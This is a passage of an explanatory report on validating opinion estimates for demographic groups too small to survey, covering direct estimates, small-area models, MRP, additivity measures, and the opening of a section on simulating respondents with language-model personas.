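# Validating simulated opinions for demographic groups too small or rare to survey

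## Why some groups cannot be surveyed and what an estimate for them would mean

An opinion survey asks a sample of people the same questions and uses their answers to estimate what a whole population thinks. Readers usually also want results for groups within the population, such as women, Catholics or people over 70, and for combinations of attributes, such as Black Republicans or elderly atheists of one ethnicity. A group that shares such a combination is called a cell. A survey that describes the country well may include only a few dozen members of a given cell, or none. Statisticians have methods for estimating opinion in such groups anyway. More recently, researchers and companies have begun asking language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, to answer in the group's place.

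### How cells multiply

Survey groups run short of respondents because each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) sorts the members of a large American survey panel by seven attributes: age (4 values), gender (2), race (6), income (5), political party (3), religion (5) and education (6). Reporting every full combination separately would require 4 × 2 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 21,600 figures. The table shows how a survey of 10,000 people is divided as these attributes are added.

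| Attributes combined | Possible cells | Average respondents per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2,258 |
| 2 | 405 | 519 |
| 3 | 2,885 | 121 |
| 4 | 12,074 | 29 |
| 5 | 29,604 | 7 |
| 6 | 39,240 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 21,600 | 0.5 |

With all seven attributes, at least 11,600 cells stay empty even if no two of the 10,000 respondents share a cell. If every cell held the same number of people and the survey drew at random, about 13,600 would be empty. Real populations are spread unevenly across cells, which pushes the number higher. For the same reason, the averages in the table overstate how many respondents the survey has in smaller groups. Two attributes leave an average of 519 respondents per cell, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos put the number of Black Republicans in a single round of a major US panel at roughly thirty.

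Seven attributes is not excessive. The textbook chapter *Introduction to MRP* uses five (state, age, gender, ethnicity and education), which already produce 12,000 cells to fill from 5,000 respondents.

Merging cells increases the number of respondents, but the estimate then describes the combined group instead of each original one. Pew Research Center, which runs the panel that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used, could report on an "other faiths" category, but it would combine Hindus, Unitarians and Yoruba, and Pew thinks the result would rarely be informative.

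### The direct estimate and its error

The obvious estimate for a cell is the weighted average of its own respondents' answers. The weights correct known imbalances, so if young men are scarce in the sample, each young man's answer counts for more. Statisticians call this average the direct estimate because it uses only observations from the group of interest. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) formally describes it as placing a weight of zero on everyone else.

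One part of its error is luck. Draw the sample again, different people turn up, and the estimate moves. The standard error measures the typical size of that movement. Pollsters usually publish the margin of error, which is 1.96 standard errors. For a share $p$ among $n$ respondents drawn at random,

$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and an interval of that width on either side of the estimate contains the true share in about 95 samples out of 100.

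If thirty respondents split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 18 points, so a reported 50% is compatible with anything from 32% to 68%. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 5 points takes about 385 respondents. If the group makes up 0.6% of adults, a pollster must interview about 64,000 adults to reach 385 of its members.

Real surveys are less precise than this. Pew Research Center's *Sample sizes and margins of sampling error* (2025) lists 366 Black adults who are Republicans or lean Republican among the 36,908 respondents to its Religious Landscape Study, one of the largest surveys it runs. Pew gives a margin of error of 6.6 points for this group, compared with 5.1 from the formula. The likely reason is weighting, which reduces precision by making some answers count for more than others. At 6.6 points, the 366 interviews provide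 about as much information as 220 equally weighted ones. A loss of that size would raise the 64,000 interviews needed to more than 100,000.

Pew's publication rule follows from this arithmetic. It mostly reports on groups with an effective sample (the number of interviews, adjusted for the precision lost to weighting) of at least 100, which corresponds to a margin of error of about 10 points. It publishes nothing on a group with fewer than 100 actual interviews or an effective sample below 50. A typical survey of about 10,000 panel members includes just over 50 Muslims and just over 50 Hindus, so Pew does not report either group's views. The rule would also exclude a sample of thirty Black Republicans.

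A direct estimate from fewer than about ten respondents can be absurd as well as imprecise. Acero, Molina and Marín (2025), in *Small Area Estimation of General Indicators in Off-Census Years*, sought poverty rates for 24 Colombian departments crossed with four categories of ethnic identity, using a household survey of 45,749 people. Of the 96 possible cells, 85 had any respondents, and at least 32 of those had fewer than ten. The survey reached two indigenous people in the department of Huila and three in Antioquia. None of the five was poor, so the direct estimate of indigenous poverty in both departments is zero. With $p = 0$, the formula above also gives a margin of error of zero, which would mean that two or three people were enough to establish the rate with certainty. Acero and colleagues say that the zeros are unlikely to be true and that they could not estimate the error of the direct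 estimate for either cell.

The rest of the error is bias, the difference between the true value and the average estimate over endlessly repeated samples. Direct estimates have little bias when everyone in the cell is equally likely to take part, or when the weights correct for unequal participation. They can have a lot when the members who answer differ from those who don't. For example, according to a footnote in Pew's table, the figures for Asian respondents represent English speakers only. Interviewing ten times as many English-speaking Asian Republicans would shrink the margin of error but would not reduce the bias from leaving out those who don't speak English.

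The typical total error of an estimate is $\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{standard error}^2}$. An unbiased direct estimate from thirty respondents has a standard error of about 9 points. A method with a bias of 5 points and a standard error of only 3 has a typical error of under 6, so it is usually more accurate. This is why researchers use models for small groups. A statistician can compute a standard error from the sample alone, but measuring bias requires comparing the estimate with the truth, or with a much better estimate of it.

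### Four situations that look alike

We may lack good data on a group in at least four situations, which differ in whether there is a true answer to estimate.

The mildest case is the sparse cell, where a few members of the group responded. Here the estimate's target is the share of the group's living members who would pick each answer if an interviewer asked them now. Responses from thirty Black Republicans provide some evidence about that share, though it is weak.

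An unobserved cell, one with no respondents in the survey, may contain just as many people as an observed one. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, or about 12,000 per cell on average even with all 21,600 cells. An estimate for an unobserved cell has the same target as before, but *A solution in small area estimation problems* (2013) notes that direct estimators cannot be applied when the sample is empty. Acero and colleagues leave out their 11 empty cells. More funding can often solve the problem if the researcher knows before fieldwork which group matters, because the sample can then be designed to reach it. Pew, for example, has run special surveys of American Jews, Muslims and Mormons that contacted tens of thousands of people to find enough of them.

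Other groups are missing from the population table or from the list that the sample comes from. Analysts use the table's counts of people in each cell to weight respondents and to add cells up into totals, but some attributes have no official count. Congress barred the Census Bureau in 1976 from asking about religious belief or membership on the compulsory census form, according to Pew Research Center's *Why the U.S. census doesn’t ask Americans about their religion*. More than a third of the world's countries do ask about religion in their censuses, so whether a count exists depends on where the group lives. The US census has also never had a standalone question on sexual orientation or gender identity. Movement Advancement Project's *Understanding the 2030 Census and the American Community Survey* explains that the census captures only same-sex couples, through the question on how members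 of a household are related.

A survey may include plenty of atheists or gay men, and the group's opinion is still well defined, but the group's size and make-up are unknown. Without that information, nobody can check whether the atheists who responded are younger or more educated than atheists overall, or say how much their answers should count in a total. *Introduction to MRP* has this problem. Its survey records religion, but the analysis cannot use it because the census table has no matching column. For the same reason, respondents who identified as Middle Eastern have to be grouped under "Other". An analyst can take the missing counts from another large survey, but the estimate then includes error from the counts as well as from the opinions.

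Being missing from the sampling list is a more serious problem than having too few interviews. Pew recruits its panel from residential addresses, so someone without an address has almost no chance of being invited. The estimate will describe people who have homes, even if Pew adds more interviews.

A government can also put a group in this position. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September, would restrict demographic questions on the 2030 census form, and NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the form would stop asking about race. Most American population tables for this kind of work come instead from the yearly American Community Survey. According to Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the Commerce Department has banned the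 methods that protect privacy by adding small random errors to published data. Those methods are often the only way to release detailed records safely, and the Census Bureau has delayed the survey's 2025 data without giving a new date. The Williams Institute (2026), a research centre on sexual orientation and gender identity law, documents the removal from federal surveys since January 2025 of questions on gender identity and, in many cases, sexual orientation.

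Finally, when groups are defined by combining enough narrow attributes (a small faith, a rare language, an age over 90, one rural county), some will have no living members. No true share exists for such a group, because it would be a share of zero people. A method can still produce an estimate, but only of what people with these attributes would tend to think if there were any.

That hypothetical tendency exists for every cell, and in a cell of 12,000 people it nearly matches the actual share. In a cell of three, the two can be far apart, because the actual share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. An empty cell has no actual share, so an estimate can only describe the hypothetical tendency, and whether anyone could test that estimate is a separate problem. An estimate for an empty cell does little harm in a national total, because the cell gets a weight of zero. It does more harm when someone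 publishes it by itself, because it looks like any other figure. Without a population table, an analyst often cannot tell whether a cell is empty or just unobserved, and in the United States most combinations that involve religion have no such table.

### What a cell leaves out

Combined groups have a longer history in law than in research on simulated opinion. The legal scholar Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, developed the idea of intersectionality from cases in which American courts recognized discrimination against Black people, or against women, but not against Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued over a layoff by seniority. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoff. The court would hear a race claim or a sex claim but not a combination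 of the two, and it found no sex discrimination because the company had long employed white women. Part of its reason for refusing the combined claim was a worry that new protected classes would multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", which is the arithmetic used in the table above.

In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court did not let a Black woman represent all women at the company, or all Black employees, so she had to prove her case from figures on Black women alone. Crenshaw writes that this left too small a statistical sample to show discrimination. In survey terms, Black women at the company were a sparse cell, and the court would accept only a direct estimate for them.

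Crenshaw argues that the experience of Black women "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and that a remedy built for either one can miss them. She is writing about how employers and courts treat people, so her argument does not imply that survey answers will show large interactions. An opinion is additive if it follows from adding the separate effects of a group's attributes, and whatever remains is an interaction. A distribution of closed survey answers records only what share of a group chose each option on a list someone else wrote. It leaves out the seniority rule, the layoff, the reasons for each answer and any answer the list did not offer, so two groups with quite different lives can produce identical distributions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, who measure additivity in such distributions, take the same view that their test neither captures nor contradicts the structural and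 experiential account.

The categories also lose information. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of simulated survey answers, notes that its surveys keep only the first ethnic origin a person mentions and a single religious affiliation, although people may hold several identities at once. An accurate estimate for a cell therefore describes only how people whom a form puts in one category would answer questions that someone else wrote. That is still worth knowing, and it can be checked.

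### Two ways to fill the gap

One remedy is to use answers from similar people who did respond. A survey may include no woman over 70 with a degree in Vermont but still include other women, other people over 70, other graduates and other Vermonters. Small-area estimation methods combine the few answers from each such demographic cell with a model fitted to all cells. The most common version in opinion research is multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP. It estimates an answer for each cell, pulling estimates for cells with little data toward the model's predictions, and then weights the cells by census counts to produce totals. If the Vermonters hold a view that their age, sex, education and state do not jointly predict, and none of them responded, the model has no data from which to learn it.

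The other remedy is to describe the group to a language model and have it answer as a member would. Rennard and Xypolopoulos summarise the appeal as getting a thousand simulated Black Republicans in place of thirty real ones, for the price of some computer time. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes the commercial pitch to political campaigns, which offers focus groups of hundreds or thousands of artificial voters of whatever age, ethnicity, sexuality or religion the campaign wants to study. The argument for simulation is that a model trained on so much human writing may have picked up something about small groups that no survey recorded, possibly including the interactions that MRP has no data to find.

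With $n = 1{,}000$, the margin formula gives 3 points for the simulated respondents, against 18 for the thirty real people. But those 3 points describe only how much the model's answers would vary if someone ran it again. They do not measure bias, the distance between the model's answers and those of actual Black Republicans, and adding simulated respondents does not reduce that bias. There is reason to expect a good deal of it. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports for Pew that simulated samples did a poor job of estimating public opinion, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

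Smith could establish this because real Republicans and real Black adults had answered. For an unsurveyed group that comparison is unavailable, so nobody can tell a wrong estimate from a right one, whether it came from MRP or a language model. *Necessary for What?* faces the same problem. It can check simulated answers only on questions that people also answered, and only on differences between groups that the survey supports, which excludes many small groups and combinations. Any direct check therefore has to use groups that did respond, and applying the result to an unsurveyed group requires an argument that it is similar enough to them.

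## Estimating a small group from survey data with small-area models and MRP

Thirty answers from a demographic group are too few to publish on their own, but small-area estimation can combine them with answers from everyone who shares some of the group's attributes. This method uses real answers and costs little once a survey exists, so simulated respondents are only worth using where they give better estimates.

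### Weighing a cell's answers against a model

In 1979 the statisticians Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a method for estimating income in small places. It rests on two equations. The sampling equation describes how the direct estimate $y_c$ for cell $c$ differs from the true value $\theta_c$:

$$y_c = \theta_c + e_c, \qquad e_c \sim N(0, v_c)$$

Here $e_c$ is the luck of the draw, and $v_c$ is the sampling variance, which is the square of the direct estimate's standard error. The linking equation describes how the true values relate to facts known about every cell:

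$$\theta_c = x_c'\beta + u_c, \qquad u_c \sim N(0, s^2)$$

The list $x_c$ holds those facts (age group, region, education and so on), and $\beta$ holds the effect of each one, estimated from all cells together. The term $u_c$ is whatever is particular to this cell, and $s$ is the typical size of such departures. The best estimate under these assumptions is a weighted average of the cell's own answers and the model's prediction:

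$$\hat\theta_c = \gamma_c\, y_c + (1-\gamma_c)\, x_c'\beta, \qquad \gamma_c = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v_c}$$

Suppose 62% of the thirty respondents in a cell support a policy, while the model predicts 48%. The direct estimate has a standard error of 8.9 points, so $v$ is about 79. If $s$ is 5 points, then $\gamma = 25/(25+79)$, or about 0.24, and the estimate is about 51%. This method, called partial pooling, moves the estimate toward the model's prediction, and moves it further when the cell has less data. The table keeps the direct estimate at 62% and changes only the number of respondents.

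| Respondents | Standard error of direct estimate (points) | $\gamma$ | Combined estimate | Typical error of combined estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none available | 0 | 48.0% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 0.03 | 48.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 0.10 | 49.3% | 4.8 |
| 30 | 8.9 | 0.24 | 51.4% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 55.2% | 3.5 |
| 385 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 59.2% | 2.2 |

With no respondents, the estimate is the model's 48%. Thirty interviews reduce the typical error only from 5.0 points to 4.4, so almost all of the accuracy in a sparse cell comes from the model. The last column also assumes that the model's effects and $s$ are correct, and they may not be.

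Most of the judgement goes into setting $s$. If it were 2 points, the estimate for our thirty respondents would be 49%, and if it were 10, the estimate would be 56%. Statisticians can't estimate $s$ from a single cell, so they use all the cells at once. Direct estimates scatter around the model's predictions partly because of sampling error and partly because the cells' true values differ from those predictions. The sampling variance is roughly known, so subtracting it from the total variance leaves an estimate of $s^2$. When most cells are tiny, this means subtracting one large, uncertain number from another, and the result can be zero. Then $\gamma$ is zero everywhere and the combined estimates equal the model's predictions exactly, which is easy to spot in the output.

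The estimate of the sampling variance can also be wrong. The usual formula gives zero for Acero and colleagues' two indigenous respondents in Huila, because neither was poor. That makes $\gamma$ equal to 1 in the equation above, so the method would put all its weight on two people. Analysts avoid this by calculating $v$ from a predicted share instead of the observed one. With a predicted share near one half and $s$ at 5 points, $\gamma$ for two respondents drops to 0.02.

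### From individual answers to every cell

MRP applies the same idea to individual answers instead of cell averages. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little proposed it in 1997, and Park, Gelman and Bafumi developed it in 2004 to estimate presidential voting by state. Their predictors were sex, race, age, education and how each state had voted in the previous election. Later studies have mostly kept that list, with small changes.

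The regression step predicts the probability that person $i$ answers yes:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\beta_0 + \alpha^{\text{age}} + \alpha^{\text{ethnicity}} + \alpha^{\text{education}} + \alpha^{\text{state}} + \beta^{\text{male}} + \text{interactions}\right)$$

Each $\alpha$ is the effect of a category the person belongs to. The logit of a share $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.8 and 25% becomes −1.1. On this scale, the model can add any number of effects without predicting a share below 0% or above 100%.

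The model is "multilevel" because it also assumes that the effects of a set of categories come from a common distribution, such as $\alpha^{\text{age}} \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{\text{age}})$. *Introduction to MRP* explains why this matters with an imagined survey of ten Hispanic respondents, none of whom agrees with a statement. An ordinary regression would estimate the effect for Hispanic respondents as minus infinity, which implies that no Hispanic person ever agrees. The multilevel model estimates a negative but moderate effect, pulled toward the average of the other ethnic groups, and it gives a category with no respondents that average.

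For states, the model can improve on a plain average by letting each state's expected effect depend on its region and its Republican vote share in 2016, as in the textbook's example. A survey may include very few Vermonters, but Vermont's election result is public, so the model can use it to place Vermont among states that vote similarly.

The poststratification step weights these predictions by the population table's counts. The first row of the textbook's table records 23,948 white men in Alabama aged 18 to 29 who did not finish high school. If $N_c$ is the count in row $c$ and $\hat\theta_c$ the predicted share, the estimate for any larger group $S$ is

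$$\hat\theta_S = \frac{\sum_{c \in S} N_c \hat\theta_c}{\sum_{c \in S} N_c}$$

The next two rows count 59,378 young white Alabama men who finished their education at high school and 104,855 with some college. If the model predicted 50%, 55% and 45% support in these three rows, the population-weighted average would be 48.8%. This is below the simple average of 50% because the largest row has the lowest support.

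Most users of MRP want an estimate for a state, which averages over hundreds of rows, so some of the errors in single rows cancel out. An estimate for Black Republicans or elderly atheists averages over far fewer rows, and in an estimate for a single row no errors cancel. MRP's good record on states is therefore weaker evidence of its accuracy for small demographic groups than it looks.

### What the model predicts for a cell nobody reached

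MRP produces an estimate for every cell, including those with no respondents. Suppose an additive model uses only age and sex, and the survey reached no women over 70. In the survey, 60% of younger women, 50% of younger men and 40% of older men support a policy. Younger women are 10 points more favourable than younger men, so the model adds 10 points to the older men's 40% and estimates 50% support among older women. This assumes that the gap between the sexes is the same in both age groups, which the survey did not observe.

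Suppose the baseline on the logit scale is even (a logit of 0), and a group has one attribute with an effect of +0.8 and another with an effect of −1.1. The sum is −0.3, which converts to 43%. If the group also has an interaction of unknown size, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% range for the sum runs from −0.89 to +0.29, or from 29% to 57%. That range does not include uncertainty about the two effects, the baseline, or whether the respondents resemble the people who refused.

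The figure of 0.3 can be compared with the interactions in the model from *Introduction to MRP*, which was fitted to a question about whether employers may refuse to cover abortion. Their standard deviations are 0.08 (education with ethnicity), 0.20 (education with age) and 0.22 (sex with ethnicity), and three independent terms of those sizes have a combined standard deviation of 0.31. But these interactions involve only two attributes each, and each combination has plenty of respondents on average, so the survey can estimate them. The uncertainty about an unobserved cell comes mostly from interactions among three or more attributes, which the model effectively sets to exactly zero by leaving them out.

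An interval around an MRP estimate can therefore be much too narrow for an unobserved cell. If the model has a term for each full cell, the interval will widen where there are no respondents. Without such terms, the interval reflects only uncertainty about the separate effects, which a large survey estimates well. A tight interval for a group that nobody interviewed is a reason to check whether the model's formula includes these terms before trusting it.

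Additivity also depends on the scale. An effect of +0.8 on the logit scale raises 50% to 69%, but 5% only to about 10%. An effect can therefore be the same size in two groups on the logit scale but differ between them in percentage points, so "no interaction" means little unless the scale is specified.

### Choosing the predictors, the interactions and the counts

Statisticians usually spend more time choosing predictors than choosing a method, and the evidence supports this. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* reports that in Pew's earlier comparison of adjustment methods, which did not include MRP, accuracy depended much more on the variables than on the method. Adjusting on politically related variables as well as demographics gave more accurate results than adjusting on demographics alone. Raking, the common alternative to MRP, adjusts weights until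 the sample matches the population on each attribute separately. It produces one set of weights for a whole questionnaire, whereas MRP needs a separate model for every question.

Census tables contain few political variables. Ghitza and Gelman (2020), in *Voter Registration Databases and MRP*, replaced the census with a commercial database of 191 million registered voters, to which they matched 17,424 survey respondents. The database includes past turnout and, in many states, the party a person registered with. Party registration is useful for estimating the opinions of Black Republicans, because the census doesn't record party. With the database, Ghitza and Gelman could use 12 categorical factors (their earlier work used five) and 15 continuous variables. However, the estimates describe registered voters, not all adults, and some survey respondents will match the wrong person's record.

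Other researchers construct the missing counts. In *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Using Margins of Poststratifiers*, Pitts, Yomogida and colleagues studied people with HIV in New York City, for whom a full cross-tabulation cannot be published because of confidentiality. They estimated the joint counts from the separate totals for each attribute and their own sample. They warn that treating these estimates as true counts can make the final intervals too narrow. Morris (2026), in *Accurate Local-Level Estimation of U.S. Public Opinion*, likewise describes a commercial system that adds turnout to a census-derived table.

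If a survey records religion, a regression can use it to predict an answer for Black atheist women over 70 with a degree in Ohio, even without a population count for that group. An estimate for elderly Black atheists in general does require counts, because it combines predictions for both sexes, every state and every level of education. An analyst can test how much that estimate depends on invented counts by recalculating it with counts from a different source. If the estimate moves by several points, the published uncertainty should include that movement.

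After choosing the attributes, the analyst decides which may interact. Ghitza and Gelman (2013) used MRP with "deep interactions", multilevel terms for combinations of attributes, to estimate voting among groups such as African American women in Kansas. An ordinary regression with every combination would give thousands of very noisy estimates. Multilevel terms shrink toward zero where the data are sparse, so the model can include many interactions and estimate from the survey which ones are large. The textbook's model includes an interaction between education and ethnicity because the plan was to report opinion by those two attributes. A model used to estimate a combined group should include at least the interactions among the attributes that define it.

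Standard models treat age groups as unordered, so the estimate for an age group with few respondents moves toward the average of all ages. Gao, Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman (2021) proposed structured priors, which let neighbouring categories inform each other. The estimate for a sparse group aged 80 and over would then move toward that of people in their seventies. These priors help only when the categories have a natural order or positions on a map, so they don't help with religion.

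### Correcting for who answered

These methods assume that within each cell, people who answered resemble those who did not. The 2016 American state polls are the standard warning. In *Multilevel Calibration Weighting for Survey Data*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman trace part of the polls' failure to a shortage of white respondents without a college education, particularly in the Midwest. Adjusting for race, education and region separately does not correct a shortage of people with a particular combination of the three.

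Ideally, the weights would match the population on every combination of attributes, but a survey can leave most combinations with no respondents. In the 2016 national survey that Ben-Michael and colleagues used, eight attributes produced 12,347 possible combinations for 2,062 respondents, and the combinations with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population. Their weights match each attribute's total exactly and match the combinations as closely as possible without giving a few respondents too much weight. Matching the combinations lowered the effective sample size from 1,431 under ordinary raking to 1,099, but the resulting weights predicted the Republican vote in each state better than raking alone. Even when they added an outcome model to the weights, the predicted Republican share was still somewhat too low in most states.

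They criticise MRP for "unchecked extrapolation". To predict the opinions of the unobserved older women above, MRP in effect adds younger women and older men and subtracts younger men, which gives some respondents negative weight. Their method forbids negative weights, so it can match a group that is entirely female and over 70 only if the sample includes women over 70. It therefore gives no estimate for a fully empty cell, which is arguably the right result. The method is useful for totals and for checking how far an MRP estimate depends on extrapolation.

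Election results offer another check, because they show directly how wrong a poll was. An analyst can raise or lower every cell in a county by the same amount on the logit scale until the predicted vote matches the actual one. Marble and Clinton extended this in 2026 to questions with no known answer. If a survey has too few Democrats in a county, it probably understates support for a higher minimum wage there as well. Their model estimates how county differences on one question go with county differences on another, and it transfers part of the correction. For one known outcome and one unknown one, the expected shift is

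$$E[\delta_2 \mid \delta_1] = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\,\delta_1$$

where $\delta_1$ is the correction that the election required, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes' county effects, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of those effects. Say MRP gives a candidate 45% in a county where she got 50%. The correction is about 0.20. If $\rho$ is 0.7 and the standard deviations are equal, the other question moves by 0.14, which would turn 45% into about 48.5%.

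Marble and Clinton tested this on Michigan's 2022 election with an unrepresentative sample of 2,504 people, recruited as they finished other online surveys. Plain MRP estimates of county results in an abortion referendum were off by 7.0 points on average. Correcting the estimates to match the results of the governor's race reduced the average error to 2.8 points, and adding the secretary of state's race reduced it to 2.4.

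The county correction carries over poorly to demographic cells because votes are secret, so official results exist for places but not for groups such as women over 70 or Black Republicans. The correction also shifts everyone in a county by the same amount on the logit scale. If a poll missed conservative graduates in particular, the method would fix the county total by shifting graduates and non-graduates alike, which could move some cells further from the truth. A poll's failure to match a known total is still the clearest sign that its respondents were unusual, but it does not show which cells are affected.

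### How often MRP gets opinion right

Early tests of MRP on ordinary-sized surveys were encouraging, but one study covered only two questions and another only six. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested it on 89 questions. At least 25,000 Americans had answered each question, so the researchers could treat those respondents as the whole population and each state's average as the true value. For each question, they drew 1,500 respondents at random, ran MRP, and compared its state estimates with the true values, repeating this 200 times.

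The results varied widely by question. Across the 89 questions, the average correlation between estimated and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 to 0.91, with a median of 0.56, and was below 0.50 for 33 of them. A correlation of 0.56 means the estimates account for about a third of the variation between states. The average was 0.81 on 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, compared with 0.51 on the rest. Both earlier studies had included same-sex marriage, which helps explain why their findings were so positive.

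Two conditions explained most of the variation in how well MRP did. It did well when its state-level predictors (past presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives) were closely related to opinion on the question, and when opinion varied a lot between states relative to how much it varied within them. To separate their effects, Buttice and Highton simulated populations with each condition set near the low or high end of the range they had found in the real questions.

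| State-level predictors | Differences between states | Average correlation with the truth | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | 0.17 | 85% |
| Weak | Large | 0.61 | 80% |
| Strong | Small | 0.66 | 91% |
| Strong | Large | 0.87 | 79% |

The last row has the best estimates, but their 90% intervals contain the true value only 79% of the time. Someone could use MRP in ideal conditions, rank the states well and still publish error margins that are too small.

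Doubling the sample to 3,000 interviews made hardly any difference to the MRP estimates, but increasing it to 10,000 raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75. These results don't justify going back to direct estimates, which tended to do even worse on the questions where MRP did badly.

The failure is hard to detect from a single survey. In a sample of 1,500, about half the states have fewer than twenty respondents, so their averages vary mostly by chance, and researchers can't tell how much of the real variation between states the predictors explain. The model gives little weight to a small state's own answers, so the state's estimate follows the predictors almost exactly. Poor estimates therefore look as smooth and plausible on a map as good ones. Buttice and Highton conclude that researchers should give theoretical reasons why their predictors ought to track the opinion in question.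 One warning sign is that the estimates for quite different questions all rank the states in the same order as the last election.

Auslen (2024), in *Improving Subnational Opinion Estimation from Cluster-Sampled Polls*, finds that MRP is generally less accurate with cluster-sampled polls, which interview people only in selected areas. This is a particular problem for a group concentrated in a few towns, because the survey may reach only one of those towns or none.

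In Buttice and Highton's good cases, the accuracy of state estimates came mostly from outside facts about each state, namely its election result and census profile. A demographic cell such as elderly atheists has no election result, so its estimate rests on the effects of age, religion and the other attributes that define it, unless an analyst can add the group's answers to related questions from a larger survey. Buttice and Highton also found that how strongly individual attributes such as age and education predicted opinion barely mattered for state estimates, but this is unlikely to hold for cells defined by those same attributes.

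### How much of the difference between groups is additive

If nearly all differences between combined groups follow from their separate attributes, an additive prediction for an unobserved cell will usually be close. Public health researchers have measured many times how much of these differences the separate attributes explain. They use multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), a multilevel regression that treats each combination of attributes as a group.

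Evans, Borrell and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach*, describe its two steps. The analyst first fits a model without any attributes, which measures the total variance between group averages. The analyst then adds the attributes as separate effects, and the remaining variance between groups, $\sigma^2_{2}$, is due to interactions. With $\sigma^2_{1}$ for the variance in the earlier model, the additive share is

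$$\frac{\sigma^2_{1} - \sigma^2_{2}}{\sigma^2_{1}}$$

Most applications find an additive share between 60% and 95%, according to *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025). Its main example is a study of reading scores among 5,451 German students in 40 groups, defined by sex, immigrant status, and their parents' education and occupation. Adding the separate effects of these characteristics to the model cut the variance between groups from 1,698 to 144, an additive share of 91%. Only one group departed from the additive pattern by a statistically significant amount. *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain* puts the additive share at 86%.

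Those percentages are shares of variance, which makes them sound more reassuring than they should. The standard deviation of the German groups is about 41 points around the overall average and about 12 points around the additive prediction. So even with an additive share of 91%, a group's typical difference from the additive prediction is 29% as large as its typical difference from the overall average.

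Suppose true support for a policy varies across groups with a standard deviation of 15 points. An additive share of 95% would then leave an $s$ of 3.4 points, and a share of 60% would leave 9.5. For the thirty respondents at 62%, with a model prediction of 48%, the estimate would lie between 50% and 55%, depending on the share. For a cell with no respondents, the estimate would be 48% at either share, with a 95% range of plus or minus 7 points at the higher share and 19 at the lower. At the lower end of the MAIHDA range, estimates for many unobserved cells would be too uncertain to be of much use, even before accounting for other sources of error.

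These results don't establish whether opinions fall in that range. Body mass index and reading scores are not opinions, and the German groups do not involve party or religion, the attributes most likely to combine with others in unusual ways. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measure additivity in Pew's opinion data, which is closer to what we need. In most MAIHDA applications in the health literature, 1 to 20% of all variation lies between groups, compared with 0.2 to 4% between states for most of Buttice and Highton's questions. If opinions vary between groups to a similar degree, demographic cells should meet one of MRP's two conditions more easily than states do.

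### Groups that really are unusual

Partial pooling is most likely to mislead about groups that truly depart from the pattern. The German study included three boys from immigrant families whose parents had little education but high-status jobs. Their average score was 362, and the additive prediction was 463. The final estimate was 458, because with only three students, their average received a weight of 0.05 (from the same formula as $\gamma$). The estimate would be 458 whether these three boys happened to be weak readers or boys like them really do score a hundred points below what their separate attributes suggest.

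Evans and colleagues defend this as protection against reading too much into a handful of people, and on average they are right. Leckie and colleagues prove that pooled estimates are more accurate than direct ones, especially for small groups. But their proof assumes that departures from additivity are normally distributed, and it concerns accuracy across many groups. Someone who asks about one group may have chosen it because it seems unlikely to fit the additive pattern.

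Suppose the thirty respondents come from such a group, with true support in the cell at 62% and a model prediction of 48%. Over many repeated surveys, the direct estimate would average 62%. The combined estimate would average 51%, which is 11 points too low, and its typical error would exceed the direct estimate's 8.9 points. The combined estimate's 95% interval would contain the true value in only about one survey in six.

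When $s$ is 5, only about one cell in 200 would depart by 14 points or more. But a researcher with many cells will have some that do, and the summary statistics will not reveal them. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* describes a hypothetical case in which all but one of 384 groups follow the additive pattern. The additive share would be close to 100% despite the exception. The tutorial recommends also looking at each group's interaction estimate, but notes that shrinkage can hide real interactions when groups are small.

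A single survey cannot show whether a direct estimate is far from the model's prediction because the group is unusual or because the sample was unlucky. Sampling error varies from one survey to the next, so a gap that keeps the same direction and roughly the same size across independent samples is probably real. Pooling three surveys with thirty respondents each would also raise $\gamma$ from 0.24 to 0.49 and move the estimate from 51% to 55%, provided that opinion had not changed between surveys. An unobserved cell has no direct estimate to compare with the prediction, so MRP gives 48% whether the group is typical or extreme.

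## Estimating a group by giving a language model a persona

In persona prompting, the analyst describes a member of the group to a language model and asks it to answer a survey question as that person. The method relies on the model's huge body of training text, rather than the survey, for what is particular to the group. Because it needs no respondents, it can produce an estimate for elderly Black atheists as easily as for women.

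### From a profile to a percentage

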